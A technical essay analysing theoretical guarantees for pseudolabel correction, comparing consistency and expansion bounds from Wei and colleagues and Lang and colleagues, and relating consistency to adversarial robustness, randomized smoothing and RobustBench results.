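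In the Gaussian example, both conditions can hold. Wei and colleagues show that, for a radius of $1/(2\sqrt d)$, $\mu$ falls at a polynomial rate in $d$ if the class centres are at least a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\log d}/\sqrt d$ apart. The centres can be much closer together than two typical points of the same class, so the assumption is weaker than requiring visibly separate clusters.

### Dropping the pseudolabels

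The purely unsupervised version needs only $c > 1$, because there are no wrong labels to mislead the student.

To see why a factor just above 1 is enough, look at one true class and the label that the student gives to most of it. Let $M$ be the set of inputs in the class that have some other label and at which the student is consistent. Any neighbour outside $M$ must be an input at which the student is inconsistent, as otherwise it would have the same label as its neighbour in $M$ and belong to $M$ too. If $c$ is at most 2, expansion puts at least $c-1$ times the size of $M$ outside it, so $M$ can't be larger than $R/(c-1)$. The inconsistent inputs may add another $R$ to the error. In full, the guarantee for the classifier with the lowest consistency loss is

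$$\text{error} \leq \max\left\{\frac{c}{c-1},\, 2\right\}\mu,$$

up to a swap of the label names.

This bound has no term for teacher error, but its other conditions are stricter. Expansion must hold for every set of up to half a class, whereas the pseudolabel version needs it only for sets no larger than the teacher's worst-class error. The condition that excludes constant classifiers must also hold, and the true labelling meets it only if the smallest true class has a share greater than $\max\{2/(c-1),\, 2\}\,\mu$. With $c = 1.5$, each label needs a share more than four times the consistency loss, and the error is at most $3\mu$. The pseudolabel version's lemma covers students with any amount of inconsistency, although its bound is of little use when inconsistency is high.

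Wei and colleagues remark the two versions could be combined. With the stronger expansion assumption, a student trained on pseudolabels would get a similar guarantee if its consistency loss were low.

### A hard limit in place of a penalty

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* proves a theorem of this kind. Among all students with $R(f) \leq \mu$, its objective selects the one that disagrees least with the teacher. Here $R(f)$ again measures worst-case inconsistency, and $\mu$ is again an upper limit on the inconsistency of the true labelling. A student that exceeds this limit is excluded however closely it agrees with the teacher, so the objective does not trade inconsistency against fit.

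The theorem allows each class to consist of separate groups, such as different breeds of dog. Within every group, sets of up to half the group must expand by a factor $c > 1$. The teacher must also give the correct label more often than any other label in every group, by a lead of at least $\Delta$. When the teacher's inputs and the student's come from the same distribution, the bound is

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y) \leq \max\left\{\frac{c+1}{c-1},\, 3\right\}\frac{4\mu}{\Delta}.$$

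The teacher's error affects this guarantee only through $\Delta$. With two possible labels, if the teacher is wrong on 45 per cent of every group, the correct label still has a lead of 10 percentage points, and the student's error goes to zero as $\mu$ does.

In the proof, consistency and expansion force the student to give nearly all of each group a single label, by much the same reasoning as in the unsupervised case, and the pseudolabels determine which label. Choosing a wrong label for a whole group would create more disagreement with the teacher than choosing the right one, because the teacher gives the right label to more of the group than any wrong label. The best-fitting student can therefore choose wrong labels only for groups whose combined share is small, in proportion to $\mu/\Delta$.

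The earlier class of ten inputs in two groups of five satisfies these conditions, although its expansion factor of 2.5 is too low for the main theorem of Wei and colleagues. The teacher is right on four of the five inputs in each group, a lead of 60 percentage points. With no alterations that change the true label, these conditions guarantee a student with no errors, like the one at the top of the earlier table. The variant in which the teacher is wrong on two inputs in a group of three doesn't qualify, because its lead there is negative.

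The paper attributes its better dependence on the teacher to strictly enforcing consistency, but that is only part of the explanation, because it also assumes expansion for much larger sets than the pseudolabel theorem of Wei and colleagues does. Its bound is also not always the smaller of the two. If the teacher is wrong on 10 per cent of every group and there are two labels, the lead is 0.8, and for $c \geq 2$ the bound is $15\mu$. The penalty version with $c = 6$ gives 4 per cent plus $2.4\mu$, so the hard limit gives a smaller bound only when $\mu$ is below about 0.3 per cent.

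It also removes the need to know $c$ for the objective, but the practitioner has to choose a limit $\mu$ without knowing its right value. If $\mu$ is lower than the actual inconsistency of the true labelling, it rules out that labelling, and if it is higher than necessary, the bound rises in proportion.

(The paper has a second theorem for a weaker form of expansion, which exempts sets below some size $q$. Its printed bound contains one factor of $\mu$ too many. The paper's own lemmas give $4(2\max\{q, \mu\} + \mu)/\Delta$, which does not go to zero with $\mu$ unless $q$ does too.)

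The main application is to a teacher trained on source data and a student meant for a different kind of data, the target data. The teacher can be wrong about every target input. It needs its lead only on the source data, provided that each target group, combined with a source group, satisfies the expansion condition. The bound is then multiplied by two and by a factor for how much more common a group may be in the target data than in the source data.

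### From training inputs to all inputs

All these bounds concern $R(f)$ and $D$ over every possible input, but training uses a finite sample. A large network could be consistent at every training input and inconsistent almost everywhere else, for instance if its decision boundary passed just outside the alterations of each training example.

To rule this out, Wei and colleagues require consistency with some room to spare, which they measure with the all-layer margin. Take a network, an input and a label, and add a small disturbance to the output of each layer, scaled to the size of that layer's input. The margin $m(x, y')$ is the smallest total disturbance that makes the network predict something other than $y'$. It is zero if the network already predicts something else. The version for consistency is the worst case over all the alterations of $x$, using the student's own label for $x$:

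$$m_{\mathcal B}(x) = \min_{x' \in \mathcal B(x)} m(x', f(x)).$$

If $m_{\mathcal B}(x)$ is large, the student gives every alteration of $x$ the same label as $x$, and would still do so if its internal calculations were changed slightly.

Their theorem then says that, with high probability over the choice of $n$ training inputs, every network of the given form and every threshold $t > 0$ satisfy

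$$R(f) \leq \hat P\big(m_{\mathcal B}(x) \leq t\big) + \tilde O\left(\frac{\sum_i \sqrt h\,\|W_i\|_F}{t\sqrt n}\right) + \zeta.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the share of training inputs, $h$ is the width of the widest layer, $\|W_i\|_F$ is the size of the weights in layer $i$ (the square root of the sum of their squares), and $\zeta$ is a smaller term. The notation $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

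A small change to the weights changes the margin only slightly, so the proof can use a finite list of reference networks to represent the infinitely many possible ones. If $n$ is large enough, it is unlikely that any network on the list is consistent by a clear margin on the sample but inconsistent on many other inputs. Halving the required margin doubles the middle term, and offsetting that increase takes four times as many examples.

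Wei and colleagues prove a matching bound for $D$, with the margin measured at the pseudolabel. Substituting both bounds into the lemma gives an upper bound on the true error, with $D$ and $R$ replaced by quantities defined on the training set, plus terms that shrink as $n$ grows. If a network can separate the true classes by a large margin, the number of unlabelled examples needed is polynomial rather than exponential in the dimension. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* uses the same margin bounds to adapt its theorem to finite data. Because of hidden constants, these results give a rate of improvement but no usable figure for a particular network.

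The BigGAN experiment tests more directly whether consistency carries over to images outside the retraining data. The search had found a set of images that the teacher misclassified. After retraining on pseudolabels with a consistency penalty, the student labelled 67 per cent of them correctly, although neither these images nor the neighbours from which the search began were in the retraining data. The student was more likely to correct an image the closer it was to its neighbour, as expected if correct labels spread between neighbours.

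### What a network can actually minimise

Gradient descent can't minimise $\mathcal L(f)$ directly. Disagreement and inconsistency are both counts of inputs, and a small change to the weights usually leaves the counts unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The consistency loss is also hard to compute because it depends on the worst alteration in $\mathcal B(x)$, and no one can try them all.

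Wei and colleagues therefore train on smooth substitutes (surrogates). For disagreement, they use cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which falls as the student assigns more probability to the pseudolabel. For inconsistency, they use virtual adversarial training (VAT), from Miyato and colleagues. VAT uses one gradient step to find a direction in which changing the image would most alter the student's predicted probabilities. It then shifts the image a fixed distance in that direction and penalises the difference between the predictions for the original and shifted images.

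The guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a student trained this way. VAT tests only one alteration of each image, found with one gradient step, and it may not be the worst one, so $R(f)$ can be high even when the VAT loss is low. The theoretical weights don't carry over either, because the surrogates measure differences in probability rather than shares of inputs. Wei and colleagues chose the weight of the VAT term from 3, 10 and 30 by validation accuracy, although the theory puts the relative weight between 1.5 and 2.

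Wei and colleagues also point out a more specific mismatch. Where the student's prediction differs from the pseudolabel, cross-entropy keeps pushing the student towards the pseudolabel, which stops it from becoming confident in its own prediction. An unconfident prediction can change when the input is altered slightly, even if the VAT loss is low. The surrogates therefore secure consistency mainly where the student agrees with the teacher, but the proof also needs it where the student has corrected the teacher's mistakes. To address this, Wei and colleagues drop a growing fraction of the pseudolabels during training, starting with those the student fits worst, and reward confident predictions on the affected inputs, whatever label the student predicts.

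## Is the requirement the same as adversarial robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier change its prediction. A classifier is adversarially robust at an input if no alteration within some fixed set changes its prediction. When $\eta = 0$, consistency is the same property, with the neighbourhood as the fixed set. Lang and colleagues point this out when they define consistency, and Wei and colleagues describe their consistency loss as enforcing agreement on adversarial examples.

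The two definitions differ only in how they treat neighbours that never occur in the data. Lang and colleagues weight neighbours by how often they occur, so one that never occurs can't make the student inconsistent. That arguably excludes a photograph with carefully calculated noise added, since no camera would produce it. Wei and colleagues' loss includes such photographs, and their proof needs this because two natural inputs may be neighbours only through an altered version that isn't natural itself.

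### Constant, but not necessarily correct

Researchers usually report robustness as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly both before and after every allowed alteration. Consistency requires only that the label stay the same, whether or not it is correct. The classifier that labels every film review negative is consistent on every input, but its robust accuracy on the IMDb reviews is 50 per cent.

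The theorems derive the student's correctness from its fit to the pseudolabels. The tighter theorem by Lang and colleagues limits disagreement and inconsistency combined, so the student must both agree with the teacher and be consistent on at least a fraction $q + \alpha$ of $S$. This is a minimum robust accuracy measured against pseudolabels instead of true labels. If $\alpha$ and $q$ are both 0.1, 20 per cent is enough for the theorem to apply, although the resulting bound may be no better than the teacher's error.

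The student also doesn't have to be consistent at every input. In full, the tighter bound is

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S) \leq \frac{\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde y \mid S) - \alpha(2c' - 1) + 2c'\alpha\rho}{1 - 2c'\alpha}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1 - \alpha + c\alpha}.$$

In the proof, correct labels spread from inputs that teacher and student both label correctly, so consistency matters only at those inputs. Inconsistency at inputs the student gets wrong, or at teacher mistakes it has corrected, doesn't affect the proof. Lang and colleagues include the whole inconsistent share in the bound, which is simpler, but their proof still works if $\rho$ counts only the inconsistent inputs that teacher and student both label correctly.

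The neighbourhoods also serve different purposes. Robustness researchers often use a small ball around an image so that a person would not notice the change. For the theorems, a neighbourhood of any shape is useful if it links inputs the teacher mislabels to inputs it labels correctly. If each input's only neighbour were itself, every student would be perfectly consistent, but correct labels could not spread. Making all inputs neighbours would maximise expansion, but then only a constant classifier would be consistent.

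### Hiding part of the input

The easiest way to get worst-case consistency is to hide part of the input from the student. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) splits each input into two views and assumes that either would be enough to learn from, given enough labelled examples. The teacher's label depends only on the first view, $x_1$, and the student's only on the second, $x_2$. Inputs with the same $x_2$ count as neighbours, and the student always gives them the same label, so $\rho = 0$ without any special training.

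The expansion factor follows from the assumption that the views are independent within each class. Let $U$ be the set of inputs in $S^{good}$ that the student labels correctly. Membership of $U$ within $S^{good}$ depends only on $x_2$, so we can describe it by a set $A$ of values for that view. An input in $S^{bad}$ is a neighbour of $U$ exactly when its own $x_2$ is in $A$. Hence

$$P(\mathcal N(U) \mid S^{bad}) = P(x_2 \in A \mid S^{bad}) = P(x_2 \in A \mid S^{good}) = P(U \mid S^{good}).$$

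The middle equality holds because $x_1$ alone determines whether the teacher is right, and $x_1$ is independent of $x_2$ within the class. The two outer shares are equal whatever the size of $U$, so $c = 1$ and $q = 0$. Then $c'$ is also 1, and the tighter bound becomes $(\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde y \mid S) - \alpha)/(1 - 2\alpha)$, which is the bound of Blum and Mitchell.

With two possible labels, we can also derive this result directly. Student and teacher disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If the student's true error is $e_f$, independence gives

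$$\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde y \mid S) = e_f(1 - \alpha) + (1 - e_f)\alpha = \alpha + e_f(1 - 2\alpha).$$

Solving for $e_f$ gives the bound as an equality. If the teacher is wrong on 10 per cent of a class and the student disagrees with it on 18 per cent, the student's error is 10 per cent. If they disagree on 10 per cent, the student makes no errors.

The same trick would work in the film-review example. Deleting every "incredible" and "horrible" before the reviews reach the student would make the "incredible burden" review identical to its "horrible burden" paraphrase, so even the bag-of-words student would have to give them the same label. Independence is more doubtful, because people who use "incredible" in a complaint may also write the rest of it differently from other people who complain. In that case $c$ could be below 1, but the student would still be perfectly consistent across reviews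 that differ only in those two words.

Hiding information causes errors if the hidden part determines the label. With the last word deleted, "the ending was incredible" and "the ending was horrible" look the same to the student, so it must get one of them wrong. Two independent views are also hard to find for most data. Wei and colleagues note that their setting becomes a form of co-training if an input and a random neighbour serve as the two views, but these views are highly correlated.

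### Searching for the worst alteration

A student that sees the whole input has to learn consistency. In adversarial training, the training program searches for altered inputs that fool the current network, usually by following gradients, and adds them to the training data. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls this the most successful empirical defence at the time, but cautions that it is typically impossible to tell whether the trained network is robust at a given input. We know only that a particular attack failed there, and stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind.

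The share of inputs at which an attack succeeds is a lower limit on the inconsistent share, but pseudolabel-correction bounds require an upper limit. Using the attack's success rate as $\rho$ may therefore give a bound below the student's actual error.

Standard adversarial training also causes a problem with pseudolabels, because it gives an altered input the same label as the original. If the original has a wrong pseudolabel, the student learns to repeat the teacher's mistake across the whole neighbourhood, including at neighbours that could have corrected it. The consistency penalty of Wei and colleagues avoids this by comparing the student's predictions for the altered and original inputs, without using the pseudolabel.

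### Certifying consistency by a vote

Certification replaces the search with a proof that no alteration of a given size changes the prediction. Exact methods exist, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that scaled beyond moderately sized networks. They instead used randomized smoothing, which turns any network $h$ into a new classifier $g$ that they can certify.

To classify $x$, the method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs each copy through $h$ and takes a vote. Ideally, $g(x)$ is the most probable label for $h(x + \varepsilon)$, where every coordinate of the noise $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p > 1/2$ be the probability of the winning label. The theorem guarantees that $g$ gives this same label to every input within a distance of

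$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

from $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a winning probability of 90 per cent gives a radius of 0.64, and 99 per cent gives 1.16.

The proof looks for the network that would lose the most votes if $x$ moved by some $\delta$. Moving $x$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all networks that give the winning label a probability of $p$ at $x$, the most fragile has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For this network, the probability of the winning label after the move is

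$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above 1/2 as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other network with the same $p$ does at least as well, so the guarantee holds without any assumption about the architecture or training of $h$.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to get a lower confidence limit on its probability. If this limit is above 1/2, the algorithm returns the label and a radius; otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a radius within which $g$ isn't constant is at most 0.1 per cent. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the method can't certify a radius much larger than $4\sigma$.

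This certificate is close to what the correction theorems need. It guarantees that the prediction is constant, whether or not it is correct, so it doesn't require a true label. If the certified radius at an input is at least as large as the neighbourhood, the student is consistent there. The share of inputs without such a certificate is therefore an upper bound on $\rho$, apart from the small failure probability. However, the student in the theorem must then be the voting classifier $g$, so its disagreement with the teacher has to be measured after the vote. The network $h$ only has to be stable on average under noise, so it may still have adversarial examples everywhere.

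The main restriction is the shape of the certified region. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote probabilities alone can't certify anything beyond a ball in ordinary straight-line distance. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes, including balls stretched in some directions, but also mentions a series of negative results for smoothing. The paraphrases of a review don't form a ball of any sort in the space of texts.

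But an embedding turns each text into a point, and one of the neighbourhoods suggested by Lang and colleagues is a ball around that point. For a linear classifier on embeddings, like their film-review student, certification doesn't even need a vote. If $z$ is the embedding, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant, the distance from $z$ to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|w^\top z + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

The student is consistent at any review whose embedding is further from the student's decision boundary than the neighbourhood's radius, and one short calculation per review would verify this. But Lang and colleagues used paraphrases as neighbours in their experiment, and a paraphrase can move the embedding further than any radius chosen in advance.

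### What leaderboard figures measure

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and allows an attacker to change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of the full range. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, and also lists results from stronger attacks where researchers have found them. These were the top-ranked networks in early April 2026:

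| Data set | Standard accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56 points |

An attacker can leave a picture unchanged, so a network can't be robustly correct on a picture it already gets wrong. The difference between standard and robust accuracy is therefore the share of pictures that the network labels correctly but that a known attack can make it mislabel. For CIFAR-10, this is about one picture in five.

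The full inconsistent share could be higher. The CIFAR-10 network is wrong on another 6.32 per cent of pictures, and some of those predictions may change under attack too. If they all did, and the attacks missed nothing, the inconsistent share would be 26.29 per cent. But attacks sometimes miss predictions that can be changed. The second-ranked network on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but a more tailored attack lowered it to 73.10 per cent.

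The difference is more relevant to the bound by Lang and colleagues, because their proof requires consistency only where student and teacher are both right. In the earlier example of 1,000 negative reviews, the teacher's error is 10 per cent, the expansion factor is 0.8 and the student disagrees with the teacher on 100 reviews. A fully consistent student had an error of at most 4.4 per cent. If the student's prediction could be flipped on 20 per cent of the reviews, the bound would rise to about 8.3 per cent, still below the teacher's error.

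The lemma of Wei and colleagues tolerates much less inconsistency. With the same teacher error and disagreement, $c = 6$ and an inconsistent share of 20 per cent, it bounds the student's error at 52 per cent, which is worse than the trivial bound of 20 per cent. The lemma allows every inconsistent input to be a mistake that the student has kept, even though the teacher made only half that many mistakes. In the proof by Lang and colleagues, an inconsistent input only fails to pass on its correct label.

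These calculations carry over to real networks only if the leaderboard's alterations match the theorem's neighbourhoods. If the neighbourhoods lie strictly inside the leaderboard's ball, the leaderboard overstates the inconsistency. If they are larger or have a different shape, a network with a perfect score could still be inconsistent across them. For Wei and colleagues, the ball corresponds to the alterations $\mathcal B(x)$, so consistency up to 8/255 would connect pictures up to 16/255 apart. But their alterations may also include crops and colour changes, which the leaderboard doesn't test.

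In their BigGAN experiment, some of the links to misclassified pictures had an average change of 0.024 per pixel. This can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, because that limit is a maximum for each pixel. A picture with an average change of 0.024 can contain pixels that change far more, so it may lie well outside the leaderboard's ball.

### The price in accuracy

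Methods that make image classifiers robust often make them less accurate on unaltered pictures. In the ImageNet experiments by Cohen and colleagues, more noise made larger radii possible but reduced standard accuracy:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

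They compare this with a 2019 finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarially trained networks with higher robust accuracy tend to have lower standard accuracy.

How much this matters for pseudolabel correction depends on which theorem one uses. Suppose a method makes the student more consistent but also makes it disagree with the teacher on an extra 10 per cent of inputs. In the running example, disagreement has about six times the weight of inconsistency in the bound by Lang and colleagues, so the method would have to remove about 60 percentage points of inconsistency to compensate. By the lemma of Wei and colleagues with $c = 6$, about 6 points would be enough. Under the first bound, giving up much accuracy for robustness would rarely make sense.

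The trade-off between accuracy and consistency is avoidable if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that inputs from different classes are always more than $2r$ apart, and label every point by the class of the nearest possible input. Altering $x$ by at most $r$ then leaves it within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so its label doesn't change. This classifier makes no errors and is perfectly consistent up to $r$. Wei and colleagues rely on a similar fact when they assume that the true labelling has a small consistency loss. A real network may not be able to represent such a classifier, and training may not find it, but when classes are this far apart, any loss of accuracy must come from the network or its training, not from the consistency requirement.

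Some of the loss of accuracy in the ImageNet experiments seems to come from the method. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise added to a 224 by 224 pixel picture has a typical length of about 97, nearly 200 times the certified radius of 0.5. The network loses accuracy because it has to recognise very noisy pictures, even though the guarantee covers only tiny changes. Cohen and colleagues also observe that larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise, so the loss of accuracy depends on resolution. On a smaller data set, their method with a large network had higher certified accuracy at every radius than an earlier certification method by Wong and colleagues, whose training tended to leave many of a network's weights at exactly zero.

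Standard and robust accuracy can also improve together. On CIFAR-10, the first and third networks on RobustBench come from the same paper, and the first has both higher standard accuracy (93.68 against 93.11 per cent) and higher robust accuracy. Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" is therefore too strong, although one may still exist for a fixed network and training set.

### When the prediction ought to change

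The argument about distant classes also shows where a conflict is unavoidable. A student that makes the same prediction for two inputs with different true labels, such as the 6 and the upside-down 9, gets one of them wrong. If the inputs are a distance $d$ apart, this happens once the student is consistent within a radius of $d$ around one of them, or $d/2$ around both, because the two balls then meet. Such a student is excessively invariant, meaning that it doesn't respond to something that determines the true label.

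A larger certified radius is not always an improvement. For example, the reviews "I would watch it again" and "I would not watch it again" differ by one word, and an embedding might place them close together. A certificate that the student gives both the same label could be valid, but the student would still be wrong about one of them.

Robust accuracy can hide this problem because the usual test assumes that an altered input keeps its original label. If an alteration changes the true class, the test marks the new class as wrong and the old class as correct. The assumption is reasonable for changes too small for a person to see, but much less safe for the larger neighbourhoods that expansion may require.

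Excessive invariance can also spread new errors in pseudolabel correction. Suppose the teacher labels both reviews positive, which is right for the favourable one and wrong for the unfavourable one. If the student treats the two as neighbours, consistency makes it more likely to keep the wrong label.

Lang and colleagues allow any mutual neighbourhood relation, so in theory we can delete every pair of neighbours with different true labels, and a student no longer has to ignore the word "not" to count as consistent. But a training penalty can't use this definition, because deciding which pairs to delete takes the true labels that the pseudolabels were meant to replace. In practice, we have to choose alterations that are unlikely to change the true label. Paraphrases are safer than a ball of the same reach, provided that the paraphrasing model preserves the meaning.

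## How far can consistency be relaxed before the guarantee is empty?

A student can be inconsistent in two ways. It can fail at some inputs and be consistent at the others, or its prediction at almost every input can differ from its predictions at a few neighbours. The theorem by Lang and colleagues allows a limited amount of both. The guarantee is empty once the bound on the student's error reaches the teacher's error, because the theorem then no longer shows that the student is more accurate than the teacher (though it may be). The paper doesn't say how much inconsistency makes the guarantee empty, so the tolerances below are calculated from its theorems.

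### Inconsistent inputs

Write $D$ for the student's disagreement with the teacher on $S$. The tighter bound from the previous section is then

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S) \leq \frac{D - \alpha(2c' - 1) + 2c'\alpha\rho}{1 - 2c'\alpha}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1 - \alpha + c\alpha}.$$

As before, disagreement and inconsistency together may affect at most a share $1 - q - \alpha$ of $S$.

For the negative film reviews, the teacher error is 0.11, the measured expansion factor 0.848 and the student's disagreement 0.12. This gives $c' = 0.862$ and a bound of about

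$$0.05 + 0.23\,\rho.$$

Lang and colleagues report the 5 per cent figure because they left $\rho$ out of the calculation. The bound reaches the teacher's 11 per cent at $\rho \approx 0.26$, so the student could be inconsistent on a quarter of these reviews and the theorem would still guarantee some correction. The side condition is an obstacle here only if $q$ is above 0.5.

In general, the bound is below $\alpha$ as long as

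$$\rho < 1 - \alpha - \frac{D}{2c'\alpha}.$$

For the positive reviews, the teacher error is 0.33, the expansion factor is 0.497 and the disagreement is 0.29. The right-hand side is then about −0.07, so even a fully consistent student would have no guarantee of correction.

A perfectly accurate student disagrees with the teacher exactly as often as the teacher is wrong, so $D = \alpha$ is a natural case to look at. These are the largest inconsistent shares that still leave a guarantee:

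| Teacher error | $c = 0.6$ | $c = 0.8$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 29% | 40% |
| 20% | 3% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | none | 11% | 20% |

With perfect expansion, the limit is $1/2 - \alpha$. Disagreement with the teacher quickly reduces the tolerance. At a teacher error of 10 per cent and $c = 0.8$, a student that disagrees on 15 per cent of inputs has no tolerance left.

An inconsistent input weakens the guarantee only slightly, because its only effect is that it fails to pass on its label. In the running example of 1,000 negative reviews, with 100 wrong pseudolabels, $c = 0.8$ and 100 disagreements, each inconsistent review reduces the number of guaranteed corrections by about 0.1. A missing correction counts twice, for the same reason as in the lemma of Wei and colleagues, so each inconsistent review can add about 0.2 errors. At the limit of about 288 inconsistent reviews, the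 student may correct only 50 of the teacher's mistakes and add 50 new ones, which leaves it exactly as accurate as the teacher.

The simplified bound in the paper's main text becomes empty at a much smaller $\rho$. For the negative film reviews, it is about $0.09 + 0.28\rho$, which reaches 11 per cent at $\rho \approx 0.07$. Most of the loss relative to the tighter bound comes from a constant that Lang and colleagues fixed at 3/4 for convenience. With the best constant, the two bounds are equal for a fully consistent student.

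### Why the other theorem tolerates so little

The lemma of Wei and colleagues charges much more for inconsistency. Take $c = 6$, as in their Gaussian example, and set teacher error and disagreement both at 15 per cent. Their bound on the student's error is then

$$0.06 + 2.4\,R,$$

where $R$ is the consistency loss. It reaches 15 per cent at $R \approx 0.04$.

For the same teacher error and disagreement, and the expansion factor of the negative film reviews, the bound by Lang and colleagues is $0.054 + 0.35\rho$. It is nearly the same as the other bound for a fully consistent student, but it doesn't reach 15 per cent until $\rho \approx 0.27$.

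A different choice of $c$ wouldn't help much. When $D$ equals the teacher error $e$, the lemma of Wei and colleagues guarantees correction only if

$$R < \frac{e\,(c - 3)}{2c}.$$

The expansion factor $c$ can't exceed $1/e$, where $e$ is the teacher's error rate, so the right-hand side is at most $e(1 - 3e)/2$, which peaks at 1/24 when $e = 1/6$. The guarantee therefore allows at most about 4.2 per cent inconsistency, whatever the teacher error and expansion, unless the student disagrees with the teacher less often than a perfect student would.

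Some of the gap may arise because $R$ covers only alterations of an input, not its neighbours, so a student with an $R$ of 4 per cent could well have a higher $\rho$.

But most of the gap remains when both theorems use the same neighbourhoods. Lang and colleagues restate the result of Wei and colleagues in their own terms, as

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S) \leq D - \alpha + 2\rho + 2q\alpha,$$

and compare the coefficients of $\rho$. Theirs is $2\alpha/(1 - 2\alpha)$ in the simplified bound, and the restated one is 2. Theirs is smaller whenever the teacher error is below 1/3. At 10 per cent it is 0.25, or an eighth of the other, while at 40 per cent it would be 4.

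That comparison still flatters the restated theorem, because inconsistency also enters its side condition. Disagreement and inconsistency together may affect at most a share

$$\alpha\,\big(1 + q(\tilde c - 1)\big)$$

of $S$. Here $\tilde c$ is the size of a set's correctly labelled neighbourhood relative to the set itself, for sets of mislabelled inputs. If sets of every size expand, we can choose any $q$, but a less consistent student needs a larger one to qualify, and the term $2q\alpha$ then raises the bound.

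On the negative film reviews, $\tilde c$ is about 1.4. With the smallest $q$ for which the student qualifies, the restated bound is roughly $0.063 + 7.3\rho$, which reaches the teacher's error at $\rho \approx 0.006$. For the same student, reviews and paraphrases, one theorem therefore allows inconsistency at 26 per cent of the inputs and the other at less than 1 per cent.

The results differ because the two proofs follow the links in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues' proof starts from mistakes that the student has kept, and it can't rule out such a mistake at an inconsistent input.

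### From all neighbours to most neighbours

Everything so far uses worst-case consistency, which can be extremely strict. Suppose all 1,000 negative reviews were neighbours of one another. A student that got one review wrong would be inconsistent at all 1,000, because every review would have at least one neighbour that the student labels differently. The worst-case theorem could then guarantee nothing about this student, even though it labels 99.9 per cent of them correctly.

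Lang and colleagues also had an empirical reason to relax the condition. Earlier experiments by other researchers had found pseudolabel correction in students without adversarial training, and there is little reason to expect such students to give an input and its worst-case neighbour the same label. Their average-case version needs only $\eta$-consistency, which lets the student label up to a share $\eta$ of an input's neighbours differently from the input, so the condition can hold even if every input has adversarial examples.

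The theorem keeps its form, but $\rho$ becomes the share of inputs that fail this looser test. If we know only the average flip rate $\gamma$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\rho \leq \frac{\gamma}{\eta}.$$

If the average flip rate is at most $\gamma$, then at most a share $\gamma/\eta$ of the inputs can have flip rates above $\eta$, because a larger share would by itself push the average above $\gamma$. For instance, with an average flip rate of 2 per cent, at most 20 per cent of the inputs can have a flip rate above 10 per cent.

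The 26 per cent tolerance for negative film reviews doesn't carry over directly to the average-case theorem, because the tolerance depends on $c$ and that theorem needs a different and usually smaller $c$. If it did carry over, a student could have an average flip rate of up to $0.26\eta$, or 2.6 per cent for $\eta = 0.1$.

### Good links and bad links

Under worst-case consistency, a correct label spreads from an input to all its neighbours. Under $\eta$-consistency, some of these links between neighbours fail, so the proof has to show that enough of them remain.

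Lang and colleagues treat the inputs as a network and give the link between two neighbours $x$ and $x'$ the weight

$$w(x, x') = P(x)\,P(x').$$

Links between common inputs therefore count for more. A link is good if the student gives both ends the same label, and bad otherwise. For a set $U$, let $\tilde{\mathcal N}(U)$ be the neighbours that at least one good link connects to $U$, and let $w(V, U)$ be the total weight of the links between $V$ and $U$. The lemma says that if the student is $\eta$-consistent at every input in $U$, then

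$$w(\tilde{\mathcal N}(U), U) \geq (1 - \eta)\, w(\mathcal N(U), U).$$

To prove it, take an input $x'$ in $U$. The chance that a random neighbour of $x'$ has a different label is the weight of its bad links divided by the weight of all its links, because the factor $P(x')$ cancels. By assumption, this is at most $\eta$. Summed over $U$, bad links therefore make up at most a share $\eta$ of the total weight, so good links make up at least $1 - \eta$. Every good link ends in $\tilde{\mathcal N}(U)$. Some bad links may end there too, since a neighbour needs only one good link to belong, but they can only increase the left-hand side.

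The lemma limits the weight of the links, but the correction argument needs to know how many mislabelled inputs they reach. Ordinary expansion can't supply that number, because a large neighbourhood may hang on a few links of very little weight. Lang and colleagues therefore define the robust neighbourhood size of $U$ in a set $A$ as

$$P_{1-\eta}(U, A) = \min_{V} \big\{ P(V \mid A) : w(V, U) \geq (1 - \eta)\, w(\mathcal N(U), U) \big\}.$$

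We may discard any neighbours whose links together carry at most a share $\eta$ of the weight, and we choose them to leave as little of $A$ as possible. Robust expansion requires what remains to be larger than $c\,P(U \mid B)$, where $B$ is the set that contains $U$. When $\eta = 0$, we can discard only neighbours whose links carry no weight, so the definition reduces to ordinary expansion.

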